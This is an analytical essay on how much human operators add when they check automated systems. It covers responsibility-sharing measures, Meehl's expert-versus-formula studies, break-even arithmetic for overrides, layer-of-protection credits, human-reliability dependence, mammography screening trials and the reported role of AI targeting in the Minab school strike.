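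Measuring how closely an operator's choices match the machine's output cannot prove that the operator repeats the machine. The choices may match the output because the operator copied it or because both operator and machine were responding to the facts. To tell which, researchers would have to change the machine's output and see whether the operator's choice changed too.

Structural causal models, which represent what influences what, are designed for such questions. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, use them to divide responsibility between people and AI systems. They argue that some existing methods put too much blame on whoever contributed more to the outcome.

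The human share also does not reflect the stakes of each decision. An operator who corrects the machine's single error in 100 cases and accepts everything else has a share of about 0.08, whether that error involved a scratched panel or a cracked brake disc.

### The assumption that conditions stay the same

Douer and Meyer assume in their calculations that the machine's and the operator's accuracy stays the same over time, and they leave out decision time. Real operators often use some of the same evidence as the machine, so they have less to add than these calculations imply.

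The assumption of constant accuracy matters most to the disagreement with the first position, because defenders of the human safeguard care about the day when the machine meets conditions its engineers did not expect. If its sensitivity dropped to zero that day, the ideal share would jump to 1. An average over ordinary days doesn't show whether the operator would notice and stop following the machine, though it suggests why they might not, since following it was right on all the other days.

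*Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events* (Saad and Meyer, 2023) extended the work to situations that change. In its model, a machine must be highly sensitive to have much influence on an operator, but even a very good machine is unlikely to sway an operator who is also very sensitive. If fatigue reduces the operator's sensitivity, their share of responsibility can drop, which Saad and Meyer call a "Responsibility Cliff".

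### Blame at the cheese factory

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the measure to a dairy in Israel. When a sensor indicates that one of the dairy's 30 milk containers is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor short-circuits and reports a container as empty when it still holds milk. If the operator presses the button then, the detergent ruins the milk, and the mistake is usually discovered when green product appears on the production line.

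Each container runs empty about 4.8 times a day, so an alert is right about 99.975% of the time. The operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a container was empty with 90% accuracy. Even if an operator remembers filling a container and suspects that the alert is false, the alert still has a 99.8% chance of being right. Going to look takes 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels in lost production if the container is empty. Pressing the button when the container isn't empty flushes away milk worth 5,040 shekels on average. The expected cost is therefore about 748 shekels for checking and 11 for pressing the button, so the operator should always press it, which makes the human share zero.

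The researchers then described three incidents to five people at the dairy. In the first, an operator trusted a false alert and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The control-room operator thought the person in the story bore little responsibility, but the shift supervisor, the chief financial officer, the quality manager and a production worker held that person fully responsible. In the third, an operator doubted a correct alert and went to check, and the delay cost 750 shekels. Three of the five still held the operator responsible for the loss.

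Douer and colleagues call these answers anecdotal, and they are, because only one person in each job answered. The managers also had a point about the first incident. The shift supervisor had filled that container half an hour earlier, and a full container lasts about four hours. A phone call would have given the operator much better evidence than a 90% memory. But the control room gets about 144 of these alerts a day, nearly all of them correct, and nothing distinguished this one from the rest.

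A share averaged over thousands of alerts can't settle a dispute about a single alert, so *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) adds two measures for single events. One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the operator's own observations. The other scores how reasonable the action was, given everything the operator knew at the time.

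In their example, an aid with a sensitivity of 2.0 gives a warning to an operator with a sensitivity of 1.5. The probability that the danger is real would be 72% based on the warning alone and 1% based on the operator's observation alone, and it is 8% based on both. The operator dismisses the warning, but the danger turns out to be real. By the first measure, 79% of the information came from the operator, even though the aid is generally the better detector. By the second, dismissing the warning was entirely reasonable, though an inquiry that looked only at the ignored warning might well have concluded otherwise.

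The second measure depends on exponentials of the payoffs, so expressing the same payoffs in different units would change the score. But Douer and Meyer find that the score is close to 0 or 1 in most cases.

Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) names the kind of blame the dairy's managers expressed. In a moral crumple zone, people wrongly hold someone responsible for an action when that person had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver, while in a moral crumple zone the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. An Observer column, *Moral crumple zones*, lists the people Elish had in mind, including the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France plane and the safety driver in an Uber self-driving car.

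Experiments suggest that the tendency to blame the person is fairly general. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found that participants preferred to blame a human over an AI system even when both made the same decision. Participants also saw the system's developer as a strong cause, which reduced the blame they put on the user.

An operator with a small share may still be to blame. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* points out that people who judge responsibility may also consider someone's authority, duties and opportunities to prevent an error. An operator may have a share of zero because they had nothing to add or because they never looked. Comparing the actual share with the optimal one would help to distinguish these cases. The machine's superiority doesn't explain why an operator with good separate evidence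 never departs from its output.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, while The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gives at least 175, most of them children. According to The Intercept, an American military inquiry made a preliminary finding that the United States had carried out the attack. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites reported findings that the strike relied on outdated targeting data. The Associated Press (2026) noted in July that the Trump administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the inquiry's findings, which were still unpublished in late October.

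The role of AI is less certain. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that American planners used Maven, a system that combines surveillance and intelligence data, to help identify targets in the campaign. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises Bloomberg's account of the inquiry. In that account, officials listed overreliance on AI as one cause alongside flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts, so the newsletter's headline overstates what they said.

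If the reports of outdated data are right, anyone who approved the strike from the target record alone was in the position of the inspector with the printout. Egypt Independent reports that the military believed the site to be a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A record listing the site as a naval base would look the same whether or not the building had since become a school. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He may be right, but that human's share could still be close to zero, as it can be even for a person who makes every final decision.

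Other reports fit the position less well. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that the targeting platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency". If that is true, the officials had reason to doubt the record and overrode correct warnings from the machine. An official quoted by Egypt Independent also said that the failures went back years and involved several layers, so the software may have passed on an error that a human originally made.

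US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). These changes could catch another outdated record, provided the new check uses more recent evidence than the record.

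## The case that overruling a good machine adds errors

Even an operator who nearly always follows an accurate machine will sometimes overrule it. According to the third position, these overrulings tend to add errors, even when the operator is fairly good at spotting the machine's mistakes.

The idea comes from psychology. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, asked whether an expert predicts better than a formula when both have the same facts about a person and must choose from a short list of outcomes, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend after release. The expert weighs the facts in their head, while the formula combines them by a fixed rule.

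### Experts against formulas

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace such comparisons back to 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of parole in Illinois. Burgess took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as the type of offence and the number of earlier ones, and simply counted how many were favourable. Prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives figures for two of them. They were right about 85% and 80% of the men they expected to succeed, and about 30% and 51% of the men they expected to fail. Burgess's count was right about 86% and 51%, and it covered every man, while the psychiatrists left some undecided. (Grove and Meehl put the psychiatrists slightly ahead on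 the successes.)

A 1943 study by Sarbin bears more directly on operators, because people often defend keeping a human in the loop by saying that the human knows more than the machine. Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted new students' grades from an aptitude score and the high-school record. The counsellors had both of these, several more tests, an eight-page form the student had filled in, and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, but were worse at predicting men's.

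In 1941 Wittman built a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The scale correctly predicted the outcome for 90% of the patients who went into remission, while the psychiatric staff did so for 52%. For patients who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%. Yet many of the 30 items were psychiatrists' impressions of the patient, so clinical observation supplied good evidence, but the staff combined it badly. Someone who trusts formulas can therefore still want people to gather the information, but not to overrule the result. Grove and Meehl point out that life insurers already work this way. A doctor examines the applicant, but if the doctor's recommendation conflicts with a strong actuarial finding, the company follows the finding.

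By 1954 Meehl had about 20 comparisons of clinicians with formulas. He scored only one in the clinicians' favor, and a later correction turned that one into a tie. In 1989 he, Robyn Dawes and David Faust brought the argument to a wider readership in *Science*. They added that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions to it.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled 136 studies of health and human behaviour. Grove and Meehl had described the design and early results four years earlier. Each study had to report the accuracy of at least one prediction by human judgement and one by a fixed procedure, for the same individuals. The studies yielded 617 comparisons, on subjects including medical diagnosis, parole violation and bankruptcy. In most of the studies the experts had all the data the procedure used and more, and the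 procedure never used data that the experts lacked.

Grove and Meehl counted a study as favouring the formula or the expert only if the gap in accuracy was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were roughly level and 8 favoured the expert. Those eight had nothing obvious in common, and the experts' training and experience made little difference. In the final report, formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis. Recht cites a later meta-analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues that found a similar pattern, with 52% of 48 comparisons favouring the statistical method and 10% favouring the clinician.

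Recht thinks this outcome is close to inevitable once everyone agrees to score predictions by average accuracy. If 100 prisoners have identical files and 70 of them will stay out of trouble when released, a formula that predicts success for all of them gets 70 right. An expert who tries to pick out the 30 failures from the same files is picking at random, and will get about 58 of the 100 predictions right. To beat the formula, the expert needs information that isn't in the files and that separates the 30 from the 70.

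Recht means this partly as a criticism, since an average can leave out much that matters about a decision. But an average is the right measure of whether interventions prevent more errors than they cause. The more serious limitation is that his argument assumes the future will resemble the past, which defenders of the human safeguard doubt.

### The break-even rule

The first position's formula left out spoils. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the operator's catch rate and *f* the spoil rate. Spoils then make up (1 − *e*)*f* of all cases, and adding them to the machine errors that the operator misses gives

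final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Without the operator the rate would be *e*. The operator therefore reduces errors only if the saves, *ec*, outnumber the spoils, (1 − *e*)*f*. Rearranged, the condition is

*c* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

The right-hand side is the odds that the machine is right. An operator has to be that many times as likely to change a wrong output as to change a right one.

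| Machine accuracy | Ratio of catch rate to spoil rate needed | Highest spoil rate an operator with a 40% catch rate can afford |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.4% |

A machine that is right 95% of the time makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. An operator who catches 40% of those errors corrects 20. If the same operator wrongly overrules 3% of the 950 correct outputs, that adds 28.5 errors, and the total rises from 50 to 58.5. If the operator wrongly overrules only 1% of them, that adds 9.5 errors, and the total falls from 50 to 39.5.

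The operator with the 3% spoil rate is about 13 times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one. That would be enough to reduce errors if the machine were 90% accurate. But here right outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so the operator's changes add more errors than they remove.

The factory inspector with the separate gauge had a ratio of exactly 9, so the gauge brought no net gain. Douer and Meyer's students with the weak view and the strong aid had a ratio of just under 5, below the roughly 7 that the aid's accuracy required.

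Meehl and Rosen (1955) had made the same point about psychological tests in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*. A test for a rare condition is worth using only if it leads to more correct decisions than assuming that nobody has the condition. An operator is in effect a test for machine error, which becomes rarer as the machine improves.

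Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, treat checking AI output as a detection task, with a sensitivity to the machine's errors (d′) and a threshold for overruling it. If overruling a correct output is as bad as accepting a wrong one, their formula sets the threshold at the odds that the machine is right. For a 95% accurate machine those odds are 19 to 1, so the operator should overrule it only on evidence at least 19 times as likely to appear when the machine is wrong as when it is right.

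A catch rate of 40% with a spoil rate of 3% corresponds to a d′ of about 1.6. With the same d′ but the stricter threshold, that operator would catch only 16% of the machine's errors and spoil 0.4% of its right outputs. Per 1,000 cases, that is about 8 saves and 4 spoils, so errors would fall from 50 to 46. This small gain is the most the operator can achieve. An employer who counted only the errors caught would think the operator had got worse. Peh and colleagues warn that scoring a test this way rewards suspicion, and they would also score people on whether they leave correct material alone.

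### Unequal costs and more than two answers

So far every error has counted the same. If an uncorrected machine error costs *k* times as much as a spoil, the condition becomes

*c* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / (*ek*)

Suppose a machine passes 1,000 brake discs, 50 of which are cracked. An inspector who rejects 40% of the cracked discs and 3% of the sound ones would reject 20 cracked discs and, on average, 28.5 sound ones. Wrong decisions would rise from 50 to 58.5. But if a cracked disc on the road costs ten times as much as scrapping a sound one, the total cost of errors would fall from the equivalent of 500 scrapped discs to about 329. At these rates, the inspector lowers the total cost of errors if a cracked disc costs more than about 1.4 times as much as a scrapped one.

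Someone who sees the human as a safeguard can give this reply while admitting that operators introduce more errors than they correct. It fits an operator whose mistaken interventions are all of the less harmful kind, such as one who can stop a process but not start it. It doesn't fit a judge who overrules a risk score in both directions, detaining some people the score would release and releasing some it would detain.

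The reply also has a limit. If a cracked disc costs 100 times as much as a scrapped one, the ratio the inspector needs drops to 0.19, so even an inspector who rejected discs at random, with a ratio of 1, would save the factory money. Scrapping the whole batch would save far more. At those costs, the machine is passing too many discs, and the factory should reset it before crediting the inspector with the improvement.

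When there are more than two possible answers, an operator can see that the machine is wrong and still not know what is right. Suppose a program chooses among ten diagnoses and makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. A doctor rejects 20 of the wrong diagnoses but replaces only 10 of them with the right one and the other 10 with a different wrong one, so the true catch rate is 20% rather than 40%. With a spoil rate of 1% on the 950 correct diagnoses, the doctor removes 10 errors and adds 9.5, which leaves almost no net benefit. Some of the 10 patients given a different wrong diagnosis may also be worse off. If the doctor could send doubtful cases for another test without having to name an alternative, more of the benefit of noticing errors would be kept.

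### Less accurate alone, but perhaps right to object

The studies that Meehl and his successors collected compare experts with formulas, but most don't compare a formula with an expert who has seen its answer and can change it. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a review article, describes an imaginary hospital whose AI system is right in 90% of cases and whose doctors are right in 80%. It raises the question of how the doctors could be expected to tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones.

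If the diagnosis is a yes or no and the system and the doctors make unrelated errors, they will disagree in 260 cases out of 1,000. The system will be right in 180 of these and the doctors in 80. If the doctors overruled the system every time they disagreed, accuracy would fall from 90% to 80%. If they overruled it only in the 50 clearest cases, and were right in 40 of them, accuracy would rise to 93%. The result depends on how often they are right when they intervene, which can't be inferred from their overall accuracy of 80%. In-Mind reports that human involvement tends to lower accuracy where AI outperforms people, which suggests that people don't usually choose so well.

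Grove and Meehl argue that clinicians tend to be wrong when they think a case is special and depart from the formula. Where an expert and a formula agree, they are equally accurate, so any difference in overall accuracy comes from the cases where they disagree. If the expert were usually right in those cases, the expert would be more accurate overall, and the studies show that this almost never happens.

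The arithmetic is correct for yes-or-no questions, but the conclusion is too strong. In nearly half of the studies, the expert and the formula were about equally accurate, which implies that the expert was right in about half of the disagreements. Many disagreements also have nothing to do with special cases. An expert who gives a fact slightly the wrong weight, or weighs it differently from one day to the next, will differ from the formula without having noticed anything unusual.

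Grove and Meehl recognize this second problem. They allow that the deliberate exceptions might be good and that careless weighting might swamp them. For example, suppose an expert differs from a formula in 100 cases. In 20 of them the expert has spotted something special and is right 16 times. In the other 80 the expert has merely been inconsistent and is right 30 times. Giving up the 20 deliberate exceptions would add errors, even though the expert is right in only 46 of the 100 cases overall. A manager should therefore have the expert start from the formula's answer and depart from it only for such exceptions. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had tested this, though researchers have since measured overrides in courts, firms and clinics.

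### The broken leg

Meehl gave an example of when a person should overrule a formula. The formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but the researcher then learns that the professor broke a leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. It would be absurd to stick with 84%. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to be worth including. Each such fact is rare, but there may be so many different ones that together they affect a sizeable number of people.

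Grove and Meehl accept all this, but they explain why the example misleads. When someone is in a hip cast, observers can be nearly certain of both the cast and its effect on that person's plans for the evening. By contrast, a parole board that thinks a prisoner is truly sorry may have misread the prisoner, and remorse may be a poor guide to reoffending.

Such evidence falls far short of what the break-even rule requires. Suppose a formula that is right 95% of the time predicts that a prisoner will reoffend. The prisoner shows remorse, which is three times as common when this prediction is wrong as when it is right. Remorse is therefore a useful clue, but it raises the chance that the formula is wrong only from 5% to about 14%. A board that released everyone in this position would be wrong in about six cases out of seven.

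People also keep poor track of their exceptions. They remember the case where they could have corrected the formula and forget that the same policy would have made other predictions wrong. Grove and Meehl quote the economist Jevons: "men mark where they hit, and not where they miss". Recht points out that Meehl never denied that a clinician might notice something no formula could, but Meehl insisted on scoring the resulting guesses like any others. Someone who keeps these scores can also improve the formula by adding the facts that led to successful exceptions.

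Grove and Meehl advised that, if research bore out the value of deliberate exceptions, clinicians should be taught that the formula generally does better and that they should set a high threshold for departing from it. This advice is sound for a machine whose accuracy holds steady, but less clearly so when accuracy can collapse, because the required ratio of catch rate to spoil rate depends on the machine's error rate at the time. The operator with a 40% catch rate and a 3% spoil rate breaks even when the machine is wrong in 7% of cases. At an error rate of 5%, this operator adds 8.5 errors per 1,000 cases, and at 10% removes 13. On a day when half of the machine's outputs were wrong, the operator would remove 185, and one such day in 22 would offset the errors added on the other 21 days at a 5% error rate.

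That calculation assumes that the operator's own rates stay the same when the machine is performing badly. They may not if the operator judges the outputs using the same sensors or records that caused the machine's errors.

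## The case that independence has to be engineered

Reliability engineers, who estimate how often equipment and people fail, have long dealt with safeguards that share a weakness with whatever they guard against. They count a person as a separate safeguard only under stated conditions, which someone has to design, test and maintain. The fourth position applies this rule to operators in general.

Its formal argument starts from the first position's formula for uncaught errors, written with a conditional probability:

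rate of uncaught errors = P(machine fails) × P(operator fails | machine fails)

where the vertical bar means "given that". The second factor is 10% for the inspector with the separate gauge and 95% for the one with the printout. To bring it down, someone has to give the operator separate evidence, along with the time and practice to use it.

### Credit for answering an alarm

Many chemical companies use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to estimate how often a particular accident will happen. Analysts multiply the frequency of the fault that could cause it by the chance that each safeguard, or protection layer, fails when needed. They work in powers of ten. Stack and Delanoy, in *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies*, equate one "credit" with a failure probability of 0.1.

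Analysts usually give an operator's response to an alarm at most one credit, assuming that even a very good operator fails on one alarm in ten. Bridges and Clark (2011), in *LOPA and Human Reliability*, estimate a failure rate of about 5% when training, staffing, displays and everything else are at their best, and they round it up to 10%.

To earn the credit, the response must be independent of the original fault and of every other protection layer. If a stuck level sensor causes a controller to overfill a tank, an alarm that uses the same sensor won't sound, so the operator won't know to respond. The operator must also have time to notice the problem, diagnose it and finish the response before the accident becomes unavoidable. Bridges and Clark treat 20 minutes as the normal minimum, though some companies accept ten or even five if the operator can do everything from the control room. Analysts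 also have to check the physical details, because some manual valves take several people more than an hour to close.

The plant then has to show that the response works. If it relies on drills, each operator practises the response about once a year, and the plant records and audits the results. Bridges and Clark assume that an operator who doesn't practise a response often enough will always get it wrong.

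They are stricter still when the original fault is a human error. If one member of a work group makes the mistake, they normally give no credit for anyone else in the group catching it, including the supervisor, because colleagues quickly come to trust one another. Even maintenance and operations staff usually trust each other too much to count as separate groups. An operator who has worked beside a reliable machine for years may likewise trust it too much to count as an independent check.

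The missile-warning officers of 1980 would have met most of these conditions, since they had direct sensor data and regular practice, but they had much less than 20 minutes. The credit also covers less than what they did, because it applies to the sensor, alarm and person together as one protection layer. If the alarm fails, the analysis gives no credit for an operator who might have noticed anyway.

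### One accident with and without the credit

Suppose the level control on a chemical tank fails once in ten years, and the tank then overflows unless something stops it. When a separate high-level alarm sounds, an operator can close a valve. There is also an automatic shutdown system with its own sensor, which fails once in 100 demands. The expected frequency of an overflow is

0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

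or once in 10,000 years. Without the operator's credit, it is once in 1,000 years. If the company's limit is once in 10,000 years, it would then need a shutdown system that fails only once in 1,000 demands. The credit can therefore take the place of expensive equipment, which gives a company a reason to claim it.

Now suppose that half of the control failures come from a faulty level sensor that also feeds the alarm. The operator gets no warning in those cases and still misses one alarm in ten in the others, so the layer fails 55% of the time. The tank overflows about once in 1,800 years, more than five times as often as the analysis predicted. Even with a perfect operator, it would overflow once in 2,000 years.

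The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2011), a US government watchdog, found a mistake of this kind in the design of a radioactive waste plant at Hanford. One hazard was that flush water would flood a device that cleans exhaust gas and block the flow. The contractor, Bechtel, had to reduce that risk by a factor of at least 1,000. It counted two protection layers as reducing the risk tenfold each, so the main safety system had to supply only another tenfold reduction. But one of those layers included a valve that could cause the flood by sticking open. The Board's staff also found that Bechtel had not adequately justified the tenfold reductions it claimed for operators' actions. Without the extra layers, the safety systems that the staff examined would have had to be 10 to 100 times as reliable.

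The LOPA calculation covers one accident at a time and, like the first position's formula, leaves out spoils. An operator who shuts down a healthy process at every doubtful reading gets the same credit as one who shuts down the process only when necessary.

### When a second check repeats the first mistake

Nuclear engineers have to account for dependence between one human action and the next. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, give the example of an operator who must reopen two valves after maintenance. The system works if either valve is open, and the operator forgets to reopen a valve of this type once in 100 times. If the two lapses were unrelated, the operator would forget both valves once in 10,000 times. But the valves are next to each other, and anyone who forgets one is sure to forget the other,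 so the operator forgets both once in 100 times.

Most pairs of actions fall between these extremes. The handbook's method uses five levels of dependence. In the table, *p* is the second check's basic error rate, and the formula gives that check's error rate when the first check has failed.

| Dependence | Formula | Second check's error rate if *p* is 1% | Both fail, if the first also fails 1% of the time |
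|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *p* | 1% | 0.01% |
| Low | (1 + 19*p*) / 20 | 6% | 0.06% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*p*) / 7 | 15% | 0.15% |
| High | (1 + *p*) / 2 | 50% | 0.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1% |

(Herberger and Boring (2016), in *Human Failure Event Dependence*, print each formula multiplied by the first check's error rate, which gives the chance that both fail.)

The low-dependence formula can also be written as 1/20 + (19/20)*p*. One time in 20, the second check repeats the first mistake, and otherwise it fails at its basic rate, *p*. Training can reduce *p* but not the 1/20. Cutting the checker's basic error rate from 1% to 0.1% would lower the error rate after a first failure only from 6.0% to 5.1%. Separating the two checks enough to move from moderate to low dependence would lower the error rate after a first failure from 15% to 6%. On these formulas, a plant with a skilled checker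 gains much more from separation than from further training.

### Cases that are hard for both

With the handbook's method, an analyst has to choose a level of dependence. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, relate dependence to the difficulty of individual cases. They studied the software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. If the software and a human reader search an image separately, then

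P(both miss a cancer) = P(software misses) × P(reader misses) + covariance

The covariance is positive if the software and the readers tend to miss the same cancers, and negative if each tends to catch the cancers that the other tends to miss. It is zero if how hard a cancer is for the software to detect is unrelated to how hard it is for the readers.

*How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) gives figures for 60 cancers that show how large this term can be. It classes a cancer as difficult if at least half of the readers missed it without the software. The miss rates below are for 44 of the study's 50 readers, and the last column assumes that the software and the readers miss cancers independently within each group.

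| | Share of cancers | Readers miss | Software misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier cancers | 75% | 10% | 18% | 2% |
| Difficult cancers | 25% | 71% | 73% | 52% |
| All cancers | 100% | 25% | 32% | 14% |

If the errors were unrelated across all 60 cancers, both would miss about 8%. The other 6 percentage points are the covariance. (Elsewhere in the paper, the software correctly marks 45 of the cancers, and not the 41 implied here, so these results are approximate.)

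A different tool might miss 18 of the 45 easier cancers but only one of the 15 difficult ones. Its overall miss rate would be the same 32%, but only about 4% of the cancers would be missed by both the tool and the readers. A hospital that compared the tools by overall accuracy would see no difference. Strigini and colleagues suggest that designers may sometimes do better to make a tool less accurate overall if its errors then differ more from its users' errors.

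This formula assumes that readers study the image first and treat the software's marks only as additions. Strigini and colleagues doubted that readers always work this way, so in their second model the software's output can affect the reader:

P(reader fails) = P(reader fails | software succeeds) × P(software succeeds) + P(reader fails | software fails) × P(software fails)

This has the same form as the third position's formula for the final error rate. The first conditional probability corresponds to the spoil rate, and the second to one minus the catch rate.

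They illustrate it with invented but realistic figures, in which 90% of cancers are easy and 10% are difficult. The software misses 7% of the easy ones and 41% of the difficult ones. Readers miss 14% of the easy cancers that the software marks and 18% of those it doesn't. For difficult cancers, these rates are 40% and 90%. Overall, readers miss 18.9% of cancers. If engineers made the software miss a tenth as many easy cancers, readers would still miss 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult cancers would lower this to 17.1%. Even with perfect software, readers would miss 16.6%, because they dismiss some cancers that the software marks.

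In this example, readers' results depend heavily on the software's for difficult cancers and hardly at all for easy ones. Strigini and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove readers copy the software. A group of "difficult" cancers may include some that both readers and software can detect and some that neither can, and the two sets of results would then match even if readers ignored the software. Strigini and colleagues also expect the model to work best for small changes, since readers may become less attentive as the software improves.

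### Readers with and without an older tool

The 2013 study reanalysed a British trial in which 50 readers, 30 of them radiologists, each examined the mammograms of 180 patients twice, once with and once without a tool called the R2 ImageChecker. The original trial had found no significant effect on average. Povyakalo and colleagues found two effects that partly cancelled out. With the tool, the 44 readers who were weaker at telling cancers from healthy images found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), while the six best readers found 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 difficult cancers (3.4 to 25.7).

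The loss is larger than the gain, but there is much less evidence for it. Six readers and 15 cancers make 90 readings, so the drop amounts to about 13 more misses. Povyakalo and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and they set the boundaries between groups after seeing where the effects were, which makes a striking difference easier to find. They also picked the best readers by their scores without the tool, so some of those readers may just have done unusually well in those sessions and would have scored lower in the sessions with it anyway. They thought this had little influence, because the scores they used to rank readers were not significantly correlated with the share of cancers found.

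An earlier experiment gives some support to the finding of harm. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), 20 readers used the tool on 60 cases that included 30 cancers. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the tool left nine of the cancers unmarked and marked the wrong place on 11 others. Readers with the tool found 52% of the cancers, while 19 other readers without it found 68%. For the nine unmarked cancers, the figures were 21% and 46%.

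The researchers added the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they couldn't assign readers at random. However, 12 of the 20 readers with the tool were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it, so a lack of qualifications is unlikely to explain their lower score with the tool.

The readers with the tool also had the original films, which gave them the separate evidence that the inspector with the printout lacked. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that the absence of marks may have led the readers to search less carefully, or reassured them that a doubtful spot was harmless. Either response would have been fairly sensible, because the readers knew from the earlier trial that the tool marked most cancers, and nobody had told them that it would do much worse on this set. Access to other evidence is therefore not enough for independence if the machine's answer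 changes how people look at that evidence. Researchers have tried to solve this problem by hiding or delaying the answer.

### What newer screening trials found

US regulators approved the ImageChecker in 1998. It belongs to an earlier generation of software, so its effects on readers may not carry over to the AI systems that hospitals now use.

The largest randomised evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In one group, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, and marked suspicious areas for them. In the other, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, and correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both.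 Interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the other. That difference could be due to chance, but the results were enough to show that the AI group did not do unacceptably worse.

Results from ordinary screening programmes are also favourable. According to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, while the share of women recalled for more tests barely changed. In Denmark's programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, and false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%.

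These results make it unlikely that current tools harm screening overall in the way the ImageChecker harmed some readings. But MASAI compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not, and no group had AI alone, so the trial doesn't show how much the radiologists added to the AI. AJMC (2026) notes that the trial covered one country and one screening round, and that less experienced radiologists might have had different results.

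Other studies allow a rough comparison of AI and human readers' errors. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The system found 54% of the cancers that came to light over 39 months, while the first human reader had found 44%. It also found 25% of the interval cancers, which the screening readers had missed. Because this was less than half its overall detection rate, the covariance between AI and human errors was probably still positive.

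A smaller study, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, examined 46 interval cancers. The AI marked 16 of them correctly and marked the wrong place on another 11. Radiologists who later reviewed the images judged that 19 of the 46 had shown no sign of cancer. No second reader, however independent, could be expected to catch those 19 from the images alone.

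Some programmes have separated the human and machine readings by design. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. When the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement did better than conventional reading.

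Such a safeguard also needs maintenance. When researchers tried Google's system at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients' care, the new images differed enough from the earlier ones that they had to reset its alarm threshold. If a hospital had relied on the original validation, the safeguard would have performed differently than it expected.

### Are the credits measurements or conventions?

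A critic of the fourth position can object that its numbers look more scientific than they are. One failure in ten is a round figure that analysts apply to very different plants and people. Stack and Delanoy of Dow Chemical say safety teams often struggle to judge whether they are giving an operator the right credit. The method they developed to help teams make that judgment is meant to take at most 15 minutes.

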